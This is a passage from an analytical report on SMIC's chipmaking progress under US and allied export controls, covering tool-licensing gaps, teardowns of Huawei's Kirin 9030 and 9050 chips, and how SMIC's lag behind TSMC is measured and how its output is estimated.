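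Liang's past has also led to accusations that he brought stolen technology to SMIC. TSMC sued him after he went to Samsung, and in 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court barred him from working there until the end of that year and from disclosing TSMC's trade secrets (TIPLO, *TSCM Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung*, 2015). In the War on the Rocks essay *Export Controls Are Only a Short-Term Solution to China’s Chip Progress* (2023), Hogan mistakenly writes that Liang had been "found guilty" of leaking secrets. The case was civil, not criminal, and according to Zafar, TSMC did not persuade the court that Liang had actively leaked anything. The ruling also concerned Samsung, so it is not evidence of what he took to SMIC two years later.

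SMIC has kept seeking foreign expertise. CSIS's industry sources said SMIC received a good deal of foreign technical advice both before and after October 2022, although Americans could no longer give it after that date. In March 2025, Taiwan was investigating whether SMIC had illegally recruited engineers through a local subsidiary that posed as a Samoan company, according to Reuters' *Taiwan says China's SMIC suspected of illegally luring tech workers*.

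Money and hired engineers were not always enough. Two other state-backed companies, Wuhan Hongxin and Quanxin, recruited more than 100 former TSMC engineers and managers to make 14 nm and 12 nm chips. Tom's Hardware's *China Poaches Over 100 TSMC Engineers to Bolster Domestic Chip Industry*, citing Nikkei, reports that Hongxin offered as much as two and a half times their TSMC pay. Hongxin also hired Chiang Shang-yi, TSMC's former chief technology officer and Liang's former boss. The company ran out of cash before production began, and Chiang left within a year. SMIC already had working fabs, paying customers and nearly two decades of experience when Liang arrived, which is probably why hired engineers mattered so much there.

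### What the "close copy" finding rests on

Suspicion of theft grew in July 2022, when TechInsights examined the MinerVa mining chip. Manners quotes TechInsights as saying that "initial images suggest it is a close copy of TSMC 7nm process technology". PhoneArena's *China's largest foundry raises alarm with production of basic 7nm SoCs* noted that TSMC had already sued SMIC twice for copying, though those suits concerned much older processes.

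TechInsights started with images of the chip's structure, then compared the dimensions of the two processes, especially their standard cells, the small ready-made circuits that designers use to build a chip. Clarke's *SMIC process is 7nm, says Tech Insights* reports that the height and width of SMIC's cells put its process in the same group as the 7 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Engineers measure a cell's height in tracks, the number of parallel wires that fit across it. SMIC's cells are six tracks high, the same as TSMC's at 7 nm, while TSMC's 10 nm cells were 8.25 tracks high.

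Other measurements are less consistent with SMIC having copied TSMC's process. Jones (2022), in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, notes that SMIC's gates and wires are as far apart as those in TSMC's 10 nm process, and its fins are even further apart. SMIC made up for this with tighter cell design, such as separating neighbouring cells by a gap one gate wide instead of two, which TSMC did not do until its second 7 nm process. This gave SMIC's process a density of 89 million transistors per mm², very close to that of TSMC's first 7 nm process. Jones thinks SMIC may have adopted parts of TSMC's process, but sees too many differences to call SMIC's process a copy.

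These differences rule out an exact copy but not the use of TSMC's knowledge. SMIC might have known TSMC's settings but been unable to reproduce them. Jones takes the wide gate spacing as a sign that SMIC was still struggling with the tiny electrical contacts beside each gate and the insulation around them.

TechInsights' images also cannot show how SMIC's process came to resemble TSMC's. Former TSMC employees may have brought confidential recipes, or they may have relied on general experience. Phones with TSMC 7 nm chips had been on sale since 2018, so SMIC could have bought one and cut open the chip, as TechInsights does. And two foundries that use the same makers' machines and work without EUV will often arrive at similar solutions.

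A similarity between two chips is stronger evidence of copying when the feature could easily have been different. TSMC argued this way about Samsung's 28 nm chips, which had a diamond-shaped silicon-germanium structure like TSMC's, while IBM's was U-shaped. TechInsights named no comparable feature in its public notices on the MinerVa chip. TSMC would need documents, computer files or testimony to prove theft.

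SMIC's speed is not proof either. Clarke reports TechInsights' estimate that SMIC took two years to get from 14 nm to 7 nm, compared with three for TSMC (from 16 nm) and five for Samsung. The two-year estimate depends on MinerVa's own claim that production began in July 2021. A company that follows others should also be faster. By the time SMIC tried, TSMC had shown that 7 nm was possible without EUV, and toolmakers had years of experience with the machines.

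### How the rules let the machines through

Even the best engineers could not have made 7 nm chips without the right machines. Under what CSIS calls a "sliding scale", the United States had long allowed China to buy chipmaking tools that were some years behind the best, so the tools China could buy improved as the frontier advanced. After the 2019 block on EUV machines, China could still buy most of the other tools allowed under this policy.

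SMIC's listing in December 2020 did little to change this, because the strict part of the listing covered only items "uniquely required" at 10 nm and below. Industry sources told CSIS that a fab can sometimes reuse more than 90 per cent of its 14 nm equipment at those nodes, so hardly any etching or deposition machines were unique to 7 nm. Suppliers pointed this out when they applied for licences, and the Commerce Department often granted them.

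The House Select Committee on the CCP obtained the licensing records of two toolmakers, which it does not name:

| Applications to supply SMIC or its affiliates | Approved | Denied | Returned without action | Pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 196 from one toolmaker, January 2021 to December 2024 | 110 | 22 | 32 | 32 |
| 66 from another, January 2021 to September 2024 | 39 | 5 | 13 | 9 |

The committee says the approved exports were very likely not for advanced equipment, though much equipment works at several nodes, so some of these exports could still have helped make advanced chips. But CSIS's sources say officials denied nearly all applications for SMIC's most advanced fabs after August 2021, so the listing became stricter in practice even though its wording did not change.

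American toolmakers could also avoid some of the rules by shipping from other countries, because the 2020 listing did not cover many of the machines they built in places such as Singapore and Malaysia. CSIS found that the three largest American toolmakers' sales to China were almost equal to exports of such equipment from the United States in 2016, but about three times as large by 2024.

The rules of October 2022 were much stricter for American companies, yet they barred only a narrow set of deposition machines from all of China. They restricted most other tools only if the exporter knew that the fab made advanced chips or did not know what it made. The Japanese and Dutch controls followed only in July and September 2023, and ASML could complete deliveries under existing licences until 1 January 2024.

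Chinese companies used the delay to buy more foreign chipmaking machines. A Financial Times analysis of Chinese customs data, which CSIS cites, found that imports of these machines rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023. Most came from the Netherlands and Japan.

After the Dutch rules took effect, some Chinese fabs could still buy the NXT:1980i, one of ASML's older immersion scanners. The United States required a licence only if the machine was going to an advanced fab such as SMIC's 7 nm site in Shanghai. A fab that said it made 28 nm chips could therefore buy one, although the same machine can print 7 nm chips. The House committee found that Chinese orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while orders for two newer models covered by the Dutch rules fell to zero.

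Something similar happened with companies. Between 2023 and 2024, sales by the American toolmaker Lam Research to Chinese firms already on a US restricted list fell by about $900 million, but its sales to all firms listed by February 2025 rose by $2 billion. The committee suspects that new companies, some close to Huawei, were taking over from those already restricted. US licensing rules mostly did not bind Dutch and Japanese suppliers, so they could keep selling to listed companies. In 2024 ASML sold $2.98 billion of equipment to Chinese companies already on a US list, and Tokyo Electron sold $1.23 billion, compared with $786 million for the three big American toolmakers together.

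### The surge of 2023 and 2024

The world's five largest toolmakers earned $38 billion from China in their 2024 financial years, 66 per cent more than in 2022, according to the committee. Caixin's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025) reports that China provided 44 per cent of Tokyo Electron's revenue in 2024, and 36 per cent of both ASML's and Applied Materials'. The American Enterprise Institute puts ASML's sales to China in 2024 at nearly $12 billion.

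The increase was greatest for immersion scanners:

| China's share of the machines ASML sold, by number | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV scanners | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry lithography machines, for coarser layers | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography machines | 29% | 44% | 59% |

According to McGuire's figures, the number of immersion scanners going to China rose several-fold, so China's share did not grow simply because other customers bought fewer.

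Chinese chipmakers did not need all these machines at once. Toolmakers called these purchases "non-market demand", meaning that customers were buying for strategic reasons rather than to fill chip orders. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, said that Chinese customers would probably buy less while they worked through the machines they already had. CSIS concludes that many machines had not yet been installed.

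The surge cannot explain how SMIC developed its 7 nm processes. SMIC must have been running wafers for the Kirin 9000S by about spring 2023, and a fab needs months to install and qualify a new machine, so SMIC made that chip mostly with machines it already had. The machines it bought later in 2023 and in 2024 matter more for production volume and for N+3.

The controls and the foreign tools also overlap as explanations, because Chinese companies stockpiled tools in expectation of tighter rules. The memory maker YMTC began removing American suppliers from its supply chain in 2019, a project that occupied more than 800 people full-time, although no significant US control applied to it until 2022. Without the threat of controls, Chinese fabs would presumably have bought many of the same machines later, and better ones when they became available.

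### Three ways to get a machine

People with knowledge of the matter told Bloomberg that SMIC used machines from the American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research to make Huawei's 7 nm chip (Koc and Hawkins, 2024, *U.S. chipmaking gear helped make the advanced processor*). SMIC also used equipment from ASML. Some of those people said SMIC had obtained the American machines before October 2022. If they are right, the later ban on such sales could not have kept the machines out of the fab.

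SMIC could also have bought some machines lawfully after the American rules came in. Hogan points out that it had another nine or ten months to buy Japanese and Dutch ones. Later purchases of the NXT:1980i for less advanced fabs were also lawful, as long as the buyers kept the machines where they had said they would.

Diversion means moving a machine or part from a permitted buyer or use to a forbidden one. Patel, Ahmad and Xie of SemiAnalysis alleged in 2023 that SMIC bought tools for 28 nm production and used them for 7 nm. One industry source told CSIS that illegal diversion of materials and spare parts was "rampant". Other sources said the rumours that complete machines had been diverted were entirely false, and that third parties had diverted only parts and subsystems. CSIS had no proof either way. The House committee did not investigate illegal activity and accuses no toolmaker of any,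 so it does not settle the matter.

The evidence is fairly good for earlier purchases, very good for lawful purchases in general, and weak for the diversion of whole machines. The difference matters for policy because better enforcement would stop diversion, but only an earlier or broader rule could have prevented the lawful sales.

All of this contradicts TechInsights' 2022 headline that SMIC had reached 7 nm without Western equipment. In the text of that notice, TechInsights wrote only that sanctions restricted access to the "most advanced" equipment. TechInsights' *How SMIC joined the ranks of Intel, TSMC, and Samsung* later repeated the headline's mistake. In 2023, industry experts told CSIS that China's toolmakers together could not supply even 10 per cent of the types of advanced equipment that a 7 nm fab needs.

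### A stock of machines and a stock of chips

Before the controls took full effect, Huawei stockpiled chips and SMIC stockpiled machines. Each phone Huawei sold used up a stored processor, but SMIC can use a scanner to print new wafers for years.

The American Enterprise Institute calculates that one NXT:1980-series scanner running nonstop could expose wafers up to 2.4 million times a year. If each 7 nm wafer needed 40 exposures on such a machine, one scanner could handle up to 60,000 wafers a year, though no real fab would get near that limit. Blocking the sale of new machines does not reduce the output of those already installed.

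Machines need spare parts and servicing, however, which gives foreign governments some continuing influence over them. According to the American Enterprise Institute, ASML's immersion scanners need specialist maintenance about every six months, which the company often carries out on site. The US rules of October 2022 were meant to exploit this dependence by cutting off American parts, software updates and engineers. Washington hoped this would force SMIC's most advanced production back to a process older than 14 nm.

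Cutting off technical support did not work at SMIC. Applied Materials and Lam began withdrawing staff from China, and ASML told its American employees to stop working with Chinese customers. But Koc and Hawkins reported in 2024 that Dutch and Japanese engineers could still service many machines. CSIS's sources also described South Korean companies selling spare parts and training Chinese staff. CSIS thinks SMIC may also have a large stockpile of parts, though the stockpile, unlike the machines, runs down with use.

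### Whether tighter rules would have worked

If SMIC depended on foreign machines, withholding more of them should have slowed it down, so this explanation counts against the claim that controls are useless. The American Enterprise Institute argues for tighter controls. It wants the United States and its allies to restrict scanners according to what they can do, whatever the buyer says about their use. It also wants officials to presume denial of export licenses for all of China and to stop ASML from servicing capable machines already there.

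Stricter export controls would have had very different effects depending on when they began. SMIC was making 14 nm chips in 2019, so by then it had nearly all the equipment it needed for 7 nm. To prevent its first 7 nm chips, governments would probably have had to withhold immersion scanners and other advanced tools before it began making 14 nm chips. A strict rule in December 2020 would have come too late for N+1 but could have slowed the move to volume production on N+2. If the Dutch and Japanese had joined the United States in October 2022 and covered all immersion scanners, the Kirin 9000S might still have appeared, but China would have had far fewer machines to expand production afterwards.

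Hogan thinks that it was unrealistic to expect any rule to make SMIC go backwards once it could produce 7 nm chips, and that a better test is how much the controls impede further progress. This is right about SMIC's knowledge, which new rules can't take away, but less clearly right about its production. YMTC knew how to make its 232-layer memory but still had to abandon the product, at least for a time, when it lost American suppliers. A complete end to servicing, which nobody has tried, might similarly stop some of SMIC's production.

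SMIC's progress matched a forecast made just before the 2022 rules, which suggests that the rules did little to delay N+2, its second-generation 7 nm process. On 7 September 2022, a month before the United States announced the rules, Jones judged that SMIC could have such a process in 2023, assuming that it still had no EUV. Huawei's phone with an N+2 chip went on sale in August 2023. This is limited evidence, because it rests on one outside analyst's forecast, which did not cover how many chips SMIC would make. The forecast also cannot show whether the EUV block had slowed SMIC, because Jones had already taken that block into account.

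## Has the technical gap with TSMC widened or narrowed?

Judging by processes of similar density, SMIC is about as many years behind TSMC as it was in 2019. It began making 14 nm chips a little over four years after TSMC reached that stage, and its best process today, N+3, came roughly five years after TSMC's equivalents. The gap in density itself has narrowed, as TSMC's chips used to be almost three times as dense as SMIC's and are now about twice as dense. The gap in phone processors has widened. Huawei's best one used the same TSMC process as Apple's in 2020 and is now three or four years behind.

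Most of these comparisons depend on measurements of one chip, Huawei's Kirin 9030, which two laboratories have taken apart.

### Two teardowns of the Kirin 9030

When Huawei's Mate 80 phones came out in late 2025, observers disagreed about whether the processor was a 5 nm chip, a 6 nm chip or another chip made on N+2. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified a new process, N+3, which it described as a scaled-down version of SMIC's 7 nm-class technology. It found N+3 meaningfully denser than N+2 but "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

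A week later, TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) described N+3's performance as "approaching 5nm-class technology". Both notices could be right, since the first is about dimensions and the second about performance, but the second gives no performance figures.

A later, more detailed TechInsights report, *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*, measures the fins, the gates and the wires on every level, and works out the full set of lithography masks. The number of masks would be the best public measure of how much extra patterning SMIC has to do without EUV, but TechInsights sells those results to subscribers.

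The detailed public figures come from SemiAnalysis, whose laboratory published its own teardown in June 2026. STEEL Team and colleagues measured cross-sections of the logic and memory in both the chip and the MediaTek Helio G99, which is used in cheap phones. TSMC makes the Helio G99 on N6, a refined version of its 7 nm process that uses EUV for some layers.

| | SMIC N+3 (Kirin 9030) | TSMC N6 (Helio G99) |
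|---|---|---|
| Height of a standard cell | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Spacing of the gates | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Spacing of the fins | 30–32 nm | 34 nm |
| Height of a fin relative to its width | 9.5 to 1 | 7.8 to 1 |
| Finest metal spacing | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm |
| Patterning of the finest metal | Quadruple | Double |
| Transistor density | 113.4 MTr/mm² | 107.7 MTr/mm² |

SemiAnalysis now competes with TechInsights, and its report is partly an advertisement for its new laboratory. Still, both companies agree that the process is N+3 and that it falls short of 5 nm.

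Some of SMIC's work is at least as fine as TSMC's. Its fins are taller and narrower than those on TSMC's N6, which makes them harder to produce but lets them carry more current and gives the gate better control. STEEL Team and colleagues took only a handful of cuts, so differences of a nanometre or two are approximate. One drawback of working at this scale is that the trenches for the finest wires narrow towards the bottom more than those in the layers above, partly because they are so close together.

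The laboratory presents the comparison as a way to see the effect of export controls, since TSMC could buy any machine it wanted and SMIC could not. The comparison shows what SMIC has to do to reach a given density without EUV, but not whether the controls slowed SMIC.

### Why finer wires than Intel's do not make a better process

The finest wires in chips made on SMIC's N+3 process are 32.5 nm apart, compared with 36 nm in Panther Lake, a processor that Intel makes on 18A, its newest process. STEEL Team and colleagues put this comparison in the title of their report but called it cherry-picked.

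TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* wrongly says SemiAnalysis found that the Kirin 9030 Pro has 10 per cent higher transistor density than Panther Lake. The 10 per cent figure is the difference in wire spacing. SemiAnalysis found N+3 to be 38 per cent less dense than 18A's high-density cells.

These wires are in the lowest metal layer, which mostly connects transistors inside a single cell. Transistor density also depends on the size of the cells and on whether the layers above have room to connect the cells. Intel can space these wires farther apart because 18A delivers power from the back of the wafer, leaving the front free for signals. On N+3, power wires 55 nm wide run along the top and bottom of every row of cells. 18A also allows a tighter spacing of 32 nm, but Intel built Panther Lake largely from bigger, faster cells that did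 not need it.

Spacing also doesn't measure how well the transistors work. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* points out that 18A has gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate surrounds the channel instead of covering three sides of a fin. This design leaks less current, and 18A is considerably more energy-efficient than N+3.

SMIC used some of its finer wire spacing to add a wire to each cell instead of shrinking the cell further. N+3 has five of these wires between each cell's power wires, while SMIC's N+2 and TSMC's N6 have four. The extra wire makes the cell easier to connect but doesn't add any transistors.

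### How the density figure is calculated

Analysts calculate transistor density from the size of two typical circuits, a NAND gate, which performs a simple logical operation, and a scan flip-flop, which stores one bit. The usual formula gives the gate more weight:

density = 0.6 × (NAND transistors / NAND area) + 0.4 × (flip-flop transistors / flip-flop area)

STEEL Team and colleagues give the height of the cells and the spacing of the gates, but not the width of the two circuits. Their results fit if the NAND gate has 4 transistors across 3 gate spacings and the flip-flop has 32 across 19. For N+3, this gives:

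- NAND gate: 4 / (3 × 57 nm × 228 nm) = 102.6 MTr/mm²
- Flip-flop: 32 / (19 × 57 nm × 228 nm) = 129.6 MTr/mm²
- Weighted total: 0.6 × 102.6 + 0.4 × 129.6 = 113.4 MTr/mm²

The same widths give 107.7 for N6, which also matches the published figure. The widths are inferred from this fit, not measured, and other pairs with the same weighted total would fit equally well.

On N+2 the cells are 252 nm high and the gates 63 nm apart, so the formula gives about 93 MTr/mm². N+3 is therefore about 22 per cent denser, and the same circuit should take up 18 per cent less area. Photographs of the chips show the same reduction in a 128-kilobyte block of the system cache, which the whole processor shares. The block shrank by 18 per cent, from 0.0477 mm² in the Kirin 9020 to 0.0392 mm² in the Kirin 9030. The agreement may be partly coincidence, because memory and logic do not always shrink by the same proportion,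 and SMIC's memory cells on N+2 were unusually large.

Jones estimated that the process used for the MinerVa miner fit 89 million transistors per square millimeter, so SMIC's transistor density hardly changed between 2021 and 2023. Nearly all the increase since 2021 came with SMIC's N+3 process.

### The lag in years

One can measure the lag by matching each SMIC process to the TSMC process of similar density and comparing when each company began volume production. TSMC's dates are known to within a few months. SMIC's dates for N+2 and N+3 are estimates, made by counting back a few months from when Huawei's phones went on sale to allow for fabrication and assembly.

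| SMIC process | TSMC counterpart | TSMC volume production | SMIC volume production | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 nm | 16 nm | Mid-2015 | Late 2019 | A little over 4 years |
| N+1 (MinerVa miner) | First 7 nm process | Spring 2018 | July 2021, if MinerVa's date is right | A little over 3 years |
| N+2 (Kirin 9000S) | First 7 nm process | Spring 2018 | About spring 2023 | About 5 years |
| N+3 (Kirin 9030) | N6 | End of 2020 | About summer 2025 | About 4½ years |
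| N+3 (Kirin 9030) | N5, the 5 nm process | Spring 2020 | About summer 2025 | A little over 5 years |

The first row matches the processes by their general class, because nobody has compared them as closely as N+3 and N6.

Whether the gap widened or narrowed depends on whether SMIC's Bitcoin-mining chip counts. If it does, the gap narrowed to about three years by 2021 and then widened again. If only full processors count, the gap grew from about four years to about five and then stayed there. The second measure is fairer because TSMC's first 7 nm chips included flagship phone processors, which SMIC could not make until 2023.

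The table has two rows for N+3, one comparing it with N6 and one with N5, because the N6 comparison alone would understate SMIC's lag. TSMC introduced N6 after N5, as a cheaper option for customers who did not need its best process. By the time N6 chips were in volume production, TSMC had been making denser chips on N5 for more than half a year. The lag behind N5 is therefore a better guide to when TSMC could first have made a chip as dense as the Kirin 9030.

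A five-year lag now means a smaller gap in density than it used to. TSMC's density roughly tripled in the three years between its 16 nm and 7 nm processes, and has grown much more slowly since. SMIC said that N+1 was up to 2.7 times as dense as its 14 nm process, which implies a density of about 33 MTr/mm² or more for the 14 nm process. TSMC's 7 nm process was therefore up to 2.8 times as dense as SMIC's best process in late 2019. N3P, the version of TSMC's 3 nm process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips, is about twice as dense as N+3, at 224 MTr/mm² according to the research group Epoch AI.

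The gap has narrowed by this measure, but by McGuire's count of generations it widened from two in 2019 to three by late 2025. Both can be true because each new generation now adds less density than earlier ones did.

### Speed and energy use

Huawei's processors have lost ground to competitors in speed and battery life since 2020. STEEL Team and colleagues found that the Kirin 9030 Pro performs about as well as Android flagships from three years earlier. In one common graphics test, it is slightly faster than Apple's A16 from 2022, but the best current phone chips are about two and a half times as fast.

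The gap in energy efficiency is wider. Huawei's fastest core draws 4.5 watts. Apple's low-power core performs integer calculations 20 per cent faster on 1 watt, so it does 5.4 times as much work for the same energy.

That figure exaggerates how far SMIC is behind, because any small core is more efficient than a large one running near its limit. The large cores in Apple's M1, a 2020 laptop chip that TSMC made at 5 nm, are a fairer comparison. They draw about the same power as Huawei's prime core and are 57 per cent faster. The best Chinese-made phone chip of late 2025 was therefore still much less energy-efficient than a chip Apple had sold five years earlier.

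SMIC's manufacturing process explains only part of Apple's 5.4-fold lead. TSMC advertised power savings of roughly 30 per cent at equal speed for the move from 7 nm to 5 nm, and about as much again for the move to 3 nm. Together, these would halve a chip's power use. The difference in process therefore accounts for a factor of about two, and the rest comes from the design and size of the cores. STEEL Team and colleagues reach a similar view, rating the prime core as roughly equal per clock cycle to Arm's Cortex-X2, a 2021 design. A clean comparison would need the same core made on both N+3 and N6, which no one sells.

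Huawei's design changes have also not always improved energy efficiency. The Kirin 9030's middle cores do 17 per cent more integer work per clock cycle than those in the 9020, but their power use rose even more, so they became 7 per cent less efficient at that work. The smallest cores improved in both work per cycle and efficiency.

In AI chips, Huawei is about four years behind Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's main AI chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, has about half the computing performance of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as powerful as the Ascend 950 on paper, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to be about 17.5 times as powerful as Huawei's in 2027. Before the controls, Huawei was competitive in AI chips too.

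However, much of Nvidia's advantage comes from larger dies rather than denser transistors. The B300 has two processor dies of about 850 mm² each, close to the largest size a scanner can print, while the Ascend 950 has two of about 400 mm², so Nvidia's chip has about twice as much silicon. Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose smaller dies to improve the yield, so SMIC's limitations probably account for some of this difference too.

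Even the comparison between these two chips depends on the measure. The version of the Ascend 950 with faster memory may match the B300 in memory bandwidth per dollar, if Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 is right.

Huawei's chips have fallen further behind mainly because the company had to stop using TSMC to make them. SMIC's manufacturing has not fallen further behind in the same way.

### The Kirin 9050 Pro

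Huawei's newest phone processor, the Kirin 9050 Pro, has two stacked dies. The chip analyst Kurnal photographed both, and 凤凰网's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026) gives their area as 120.65 mm² each. The Chinese technology channel Geekerwan had a laboratory slice a chip open. Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* reports that tiny copper contacts join the dies' metal layers. About 80,000 vertical connections carry power and signals through the lower die, and the space around them takes up about 8 per cent of that die's usable area.

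According to both accounts, the upper die is made on N+3 and the lower one on N+2, but neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this. Neither TechInsights nor SemiAnalysis appears to have published measurements of the chip's transistors, so the evidence for which processes were used is weaker than it was for the Kirin 9030. Bùi also rates SMIC's processes more highly than the measurements justify, treating N+2 as about equal to TSMC's N6. By the formula above, N+2 is about 14 per cent less dense than N6.

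This is the first chip to use LogicFolding, Huawei's way of stacking circuitry. *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (2026), by Tingbo He, the head of Huawei's chip business, traces the idea to the loss of access to leading processes after 2020.

It is unclear how much logic Huawei has folded. According to Bùi, each major block of the processor spans both dies, but in the prime core most of the calculating units are on the top die and the caches are on the bottom one. *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei's LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* (Downing, 2026) describes the lower die as mostly cache and input/output circuits. The chip is therefore similar to AMD's existing processors that stack extra cache, though its connections are much denser. Tingbo He calls the first version deliberately conservative, with folding only along selected paths.

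### Density per package and density per layer

Huawei reports that folding raised transistor density from 155 to 238 MTr/mm². *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test* (Li, 2026) reports the company's claim that it did this without moving to a new node. These figures are not comparable with SemiAnalysis' figure of 113.4 MTr/mm² for N+3.

One reason the density figures differ is that Huawei and SemiAnalysis use different formulas. Huawei's Tingbo He divides 2 by the gate spacing times the cell height. For the Kirin 9030's cells, that is 2 / (57 nm × 228 nm), or about 154 million transistors per square millimeter (MTr/mm²). Huawei's 155 and SemiAnalysis' 113.4 are therefore both densities for the same cells. On SemiAnalysis' formula, Huawei's 238 would be about 175.

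The other is that Huawei counts the transistors in both layers but the area of only one. If the 238 is shared over two layers, each layer averages 119 on Huawei's own formula, compared with 155 for the Kirin 9030. The lower density makes sense if one layer comes from an older process and loses space to vertical connections. SMIC also has to make about 241 mm² of silicon for each chip, compared with about 140 mm² for the Kirin 9030.

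Stacking puts more transistors into a phone, which may reasonably matter to a phone maker, but other companies can stack better layers. The 175 MTr/mm² from two layers is less than TSMC gets from one layer of N3P. STEEL Team and colleagues applied Huawei's way of counting layers to AMD's MI450X, an AI chip that stacks a 2 nm die on a 3 nm one, and got 460 MTr/mm², compared with the 295 MTr/mm² that Huawei's roadmap reaches in 2031.

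The energy savings may matter more than the density. In Huawei's tests at equal performance, the Kirin 9050 Pro's CPU performance cores used 41 per cent less power than the Kirin 9030 Pro's, its graphics 58 per cent less and its AI processor 66 per cent less. TechSoda reports that the voltage fell from 1.1 to 0.9 volts. A chip's switching power rises with the square of the voltage, so this drop alone would cut it by about 33 per cent. Shorter wires could plausibly explain the rest of the CPU's saving.

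These are still the manufacturer's own figures, which it has not described consistently. The May paper called the 41 per cent an improvement in power efficiency, which would cut power by only 29 per cent. Even if the cut is 41 per cent, the prime core's power would fall from 4.5 watts to about 2.7 watts for the same work, and Apple's low-power core would still be about three times as efficient.

The folded chip also has a higher top speed, 3.1 GHz compared with 2.75 GHz for its predecessor. Huawei's last TSMC-made flagship, the Kirin 9000 of 2020, ran at 3.13 GHz. Huawei took six years to return to roughly that clock speed, although the new cores do more in each cycle. The research firm Bernstein, cited by 凤凰网, thinks the chip has cut Huawei's lag behind Apple from about four years to about three.

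Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights saw "little new" in Huawei's theory when the company presented it (*Huawei's Strategic Assault on Moore's Law*, 2026). That is a fair description of the principle, since engineers have long tried to shorten wires, but selling a phone with two bonded dies is a more substantial achievement. It may also depend on a gap in the controls. TechSoda quotes B.W. Yang of Taiwan's National Tsing Hua University as saying that Huawei bonds whole wafers because the machines for attaching individual dies are under strict export controls. Bonding whole wafers requires dies of equal size, which fits Kurnal's photographs.

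### What N+4 would take

SMIC's next process will be harder to develop because N+3 is already close to the limits of immersion DUV. Two of its metal layers have spacings of 38 and 40 nm. Double patterning with an immersion scanner cannot go much below 38 nm, so SMIC will need quadruple patterning to shrink either layer further.

STEEL Team and colleagues have worked out what SMIC's N+4 process might look like. SMIC could reduce the height of its cells from 228 to 198 nm by going back to four wires in the lowest layer and halving a gap between the two kinds of transistor. It could also reduce the distance between gates from 57 to 54 nm, which Intel has managed without EUV. These changes would allow 137.8 million transistors per mm², about as dense as TSMC's N5 and 22 per cent denser than N+3.

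Each of these changes has drawbacks. Fewer wires and a narrower gap leave designers less freedom. One metal layer would need a spacing of about 35 nm, which requires quadruple patterning. Another would need either the same spacing or a much looser one that would make the cells harder to connect. STEEL Team and colleagues consider each step plausible by itself, but expect N+4 to take longer and cost more than N+3 did, with less margin for error.

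They also describe a possible N+5 process, in which SMIC would move the power wires to the back of the wafer and reach 163.6 million transistors per square millimeter. SMIC would have to thin each wafer and align new contacts from the back. Epoch AI is less optimistic and expects SMIC to get no further than 5 nm-class density this decade.

SMIC could fall much further behind TSMC with N+4. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use N+4 for the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, though a phone chip might come somewhat earlier. TSMC has made N5 chips in volume since spring 2020. If SMIC matches their density in 2028, it will have done so about eight years after TSMC, compared with a lag of about five years for N+3.

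### What each view predicted

Those who think the controls slowed China expected the lack of EUV to matter little at 7 nm but a great deal at more advanced nodes. The measurements fit this fairly well. SMIC needs more patterning than TSMC for the same density, it has not reached 5 nm-class density more than five years after TSMC did, and its next advance looks harder than its last. But SMIC was already more than four years behind in 2019, so a lag of about five years is not in itself evidence of delay. If the controls slowed SMIC, they did so by stopping it from catching up, which can't be determined from measurements of its chips.

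Those who credit earlier investment and foreign tools would predict much the same result, with SMIC getting about as far as its imported scanners allow and then slowing down. N+3's wire spacings are indeed close to those limits, so the teardown evidence does not distinguish between the two views. Both sides agree that SMIC is limited by its machines, and they differ mainly on whether it would have bought and mastered better ones without the controls.

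The measurements give less support to the claim that the controls made Chinese chips more advanced than they would otherwise have been. If pressure had greatly sped up SMIC's progress, its lag behind TSMC in reaching the same density should have shrunk, but among full processors it has not. TSMC's slower progress is enough to explain why its density advantage fell from almost three times to about two.

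LogicFolding is the best evidence on the other side. Huawei clearly turned to it because the company could not get better transistors, and the Kirin 9050 Pro is probably a better chip than SMIC could have made on one layer. It is still behind what Huawei could have ordered from TSMC. The weaker claim, that the controls made China less dependent on foreign suppliers, may well be true, but a teardown cannot test it or show how many of these chips SMIC can make.

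## How many advanced chips do Chinese fabs make?

Most arguments about the controls depend on dates, but a forecast that gets the date wrong can still be right about scale. The Heritage Foundation forecast that SMIC would not soon mass-produce advanced chips without EUV. That forecast was wrong if Huawei's phone processors count as mass production, but it looks much better if the test is whether Chinese fabs can supply the country's AI companies.

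Neither SMIC nor Huawei publishes its output of advanced chips. Outsiders estimate it from either what the fabs could make or the products on sale. Both methods need a figure for yield, the number outsiders know least about.

### From wafers to working chips

To work forwards, an analyst multiplies the number of wafers a fab processes each month by the number of dies on a wafer and by the yield. The standard formula for the number of dies is

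dies per wafer = π(d/2)² / A − πd / √(2A)

where d is the wafer's diameter and A the die's area. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of the die, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor measures about 140 mm², so a 300 mm wafer has room for 505 − 56, or about 449. If 20 per cent of them work, the fab gets roughly 90 good dies from each wafer. If 60 per cent work, it gets about 270.

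If Huawei sold 30 million phones a year with a chip of this size, SMIC would need about 28,000 wafers a month at a 20 per cent yield, but only 9,300 at 60 per cent. Phone sales alone therefore don't show whether SMIC has a large production line with a low yield or a small one with a high yield.

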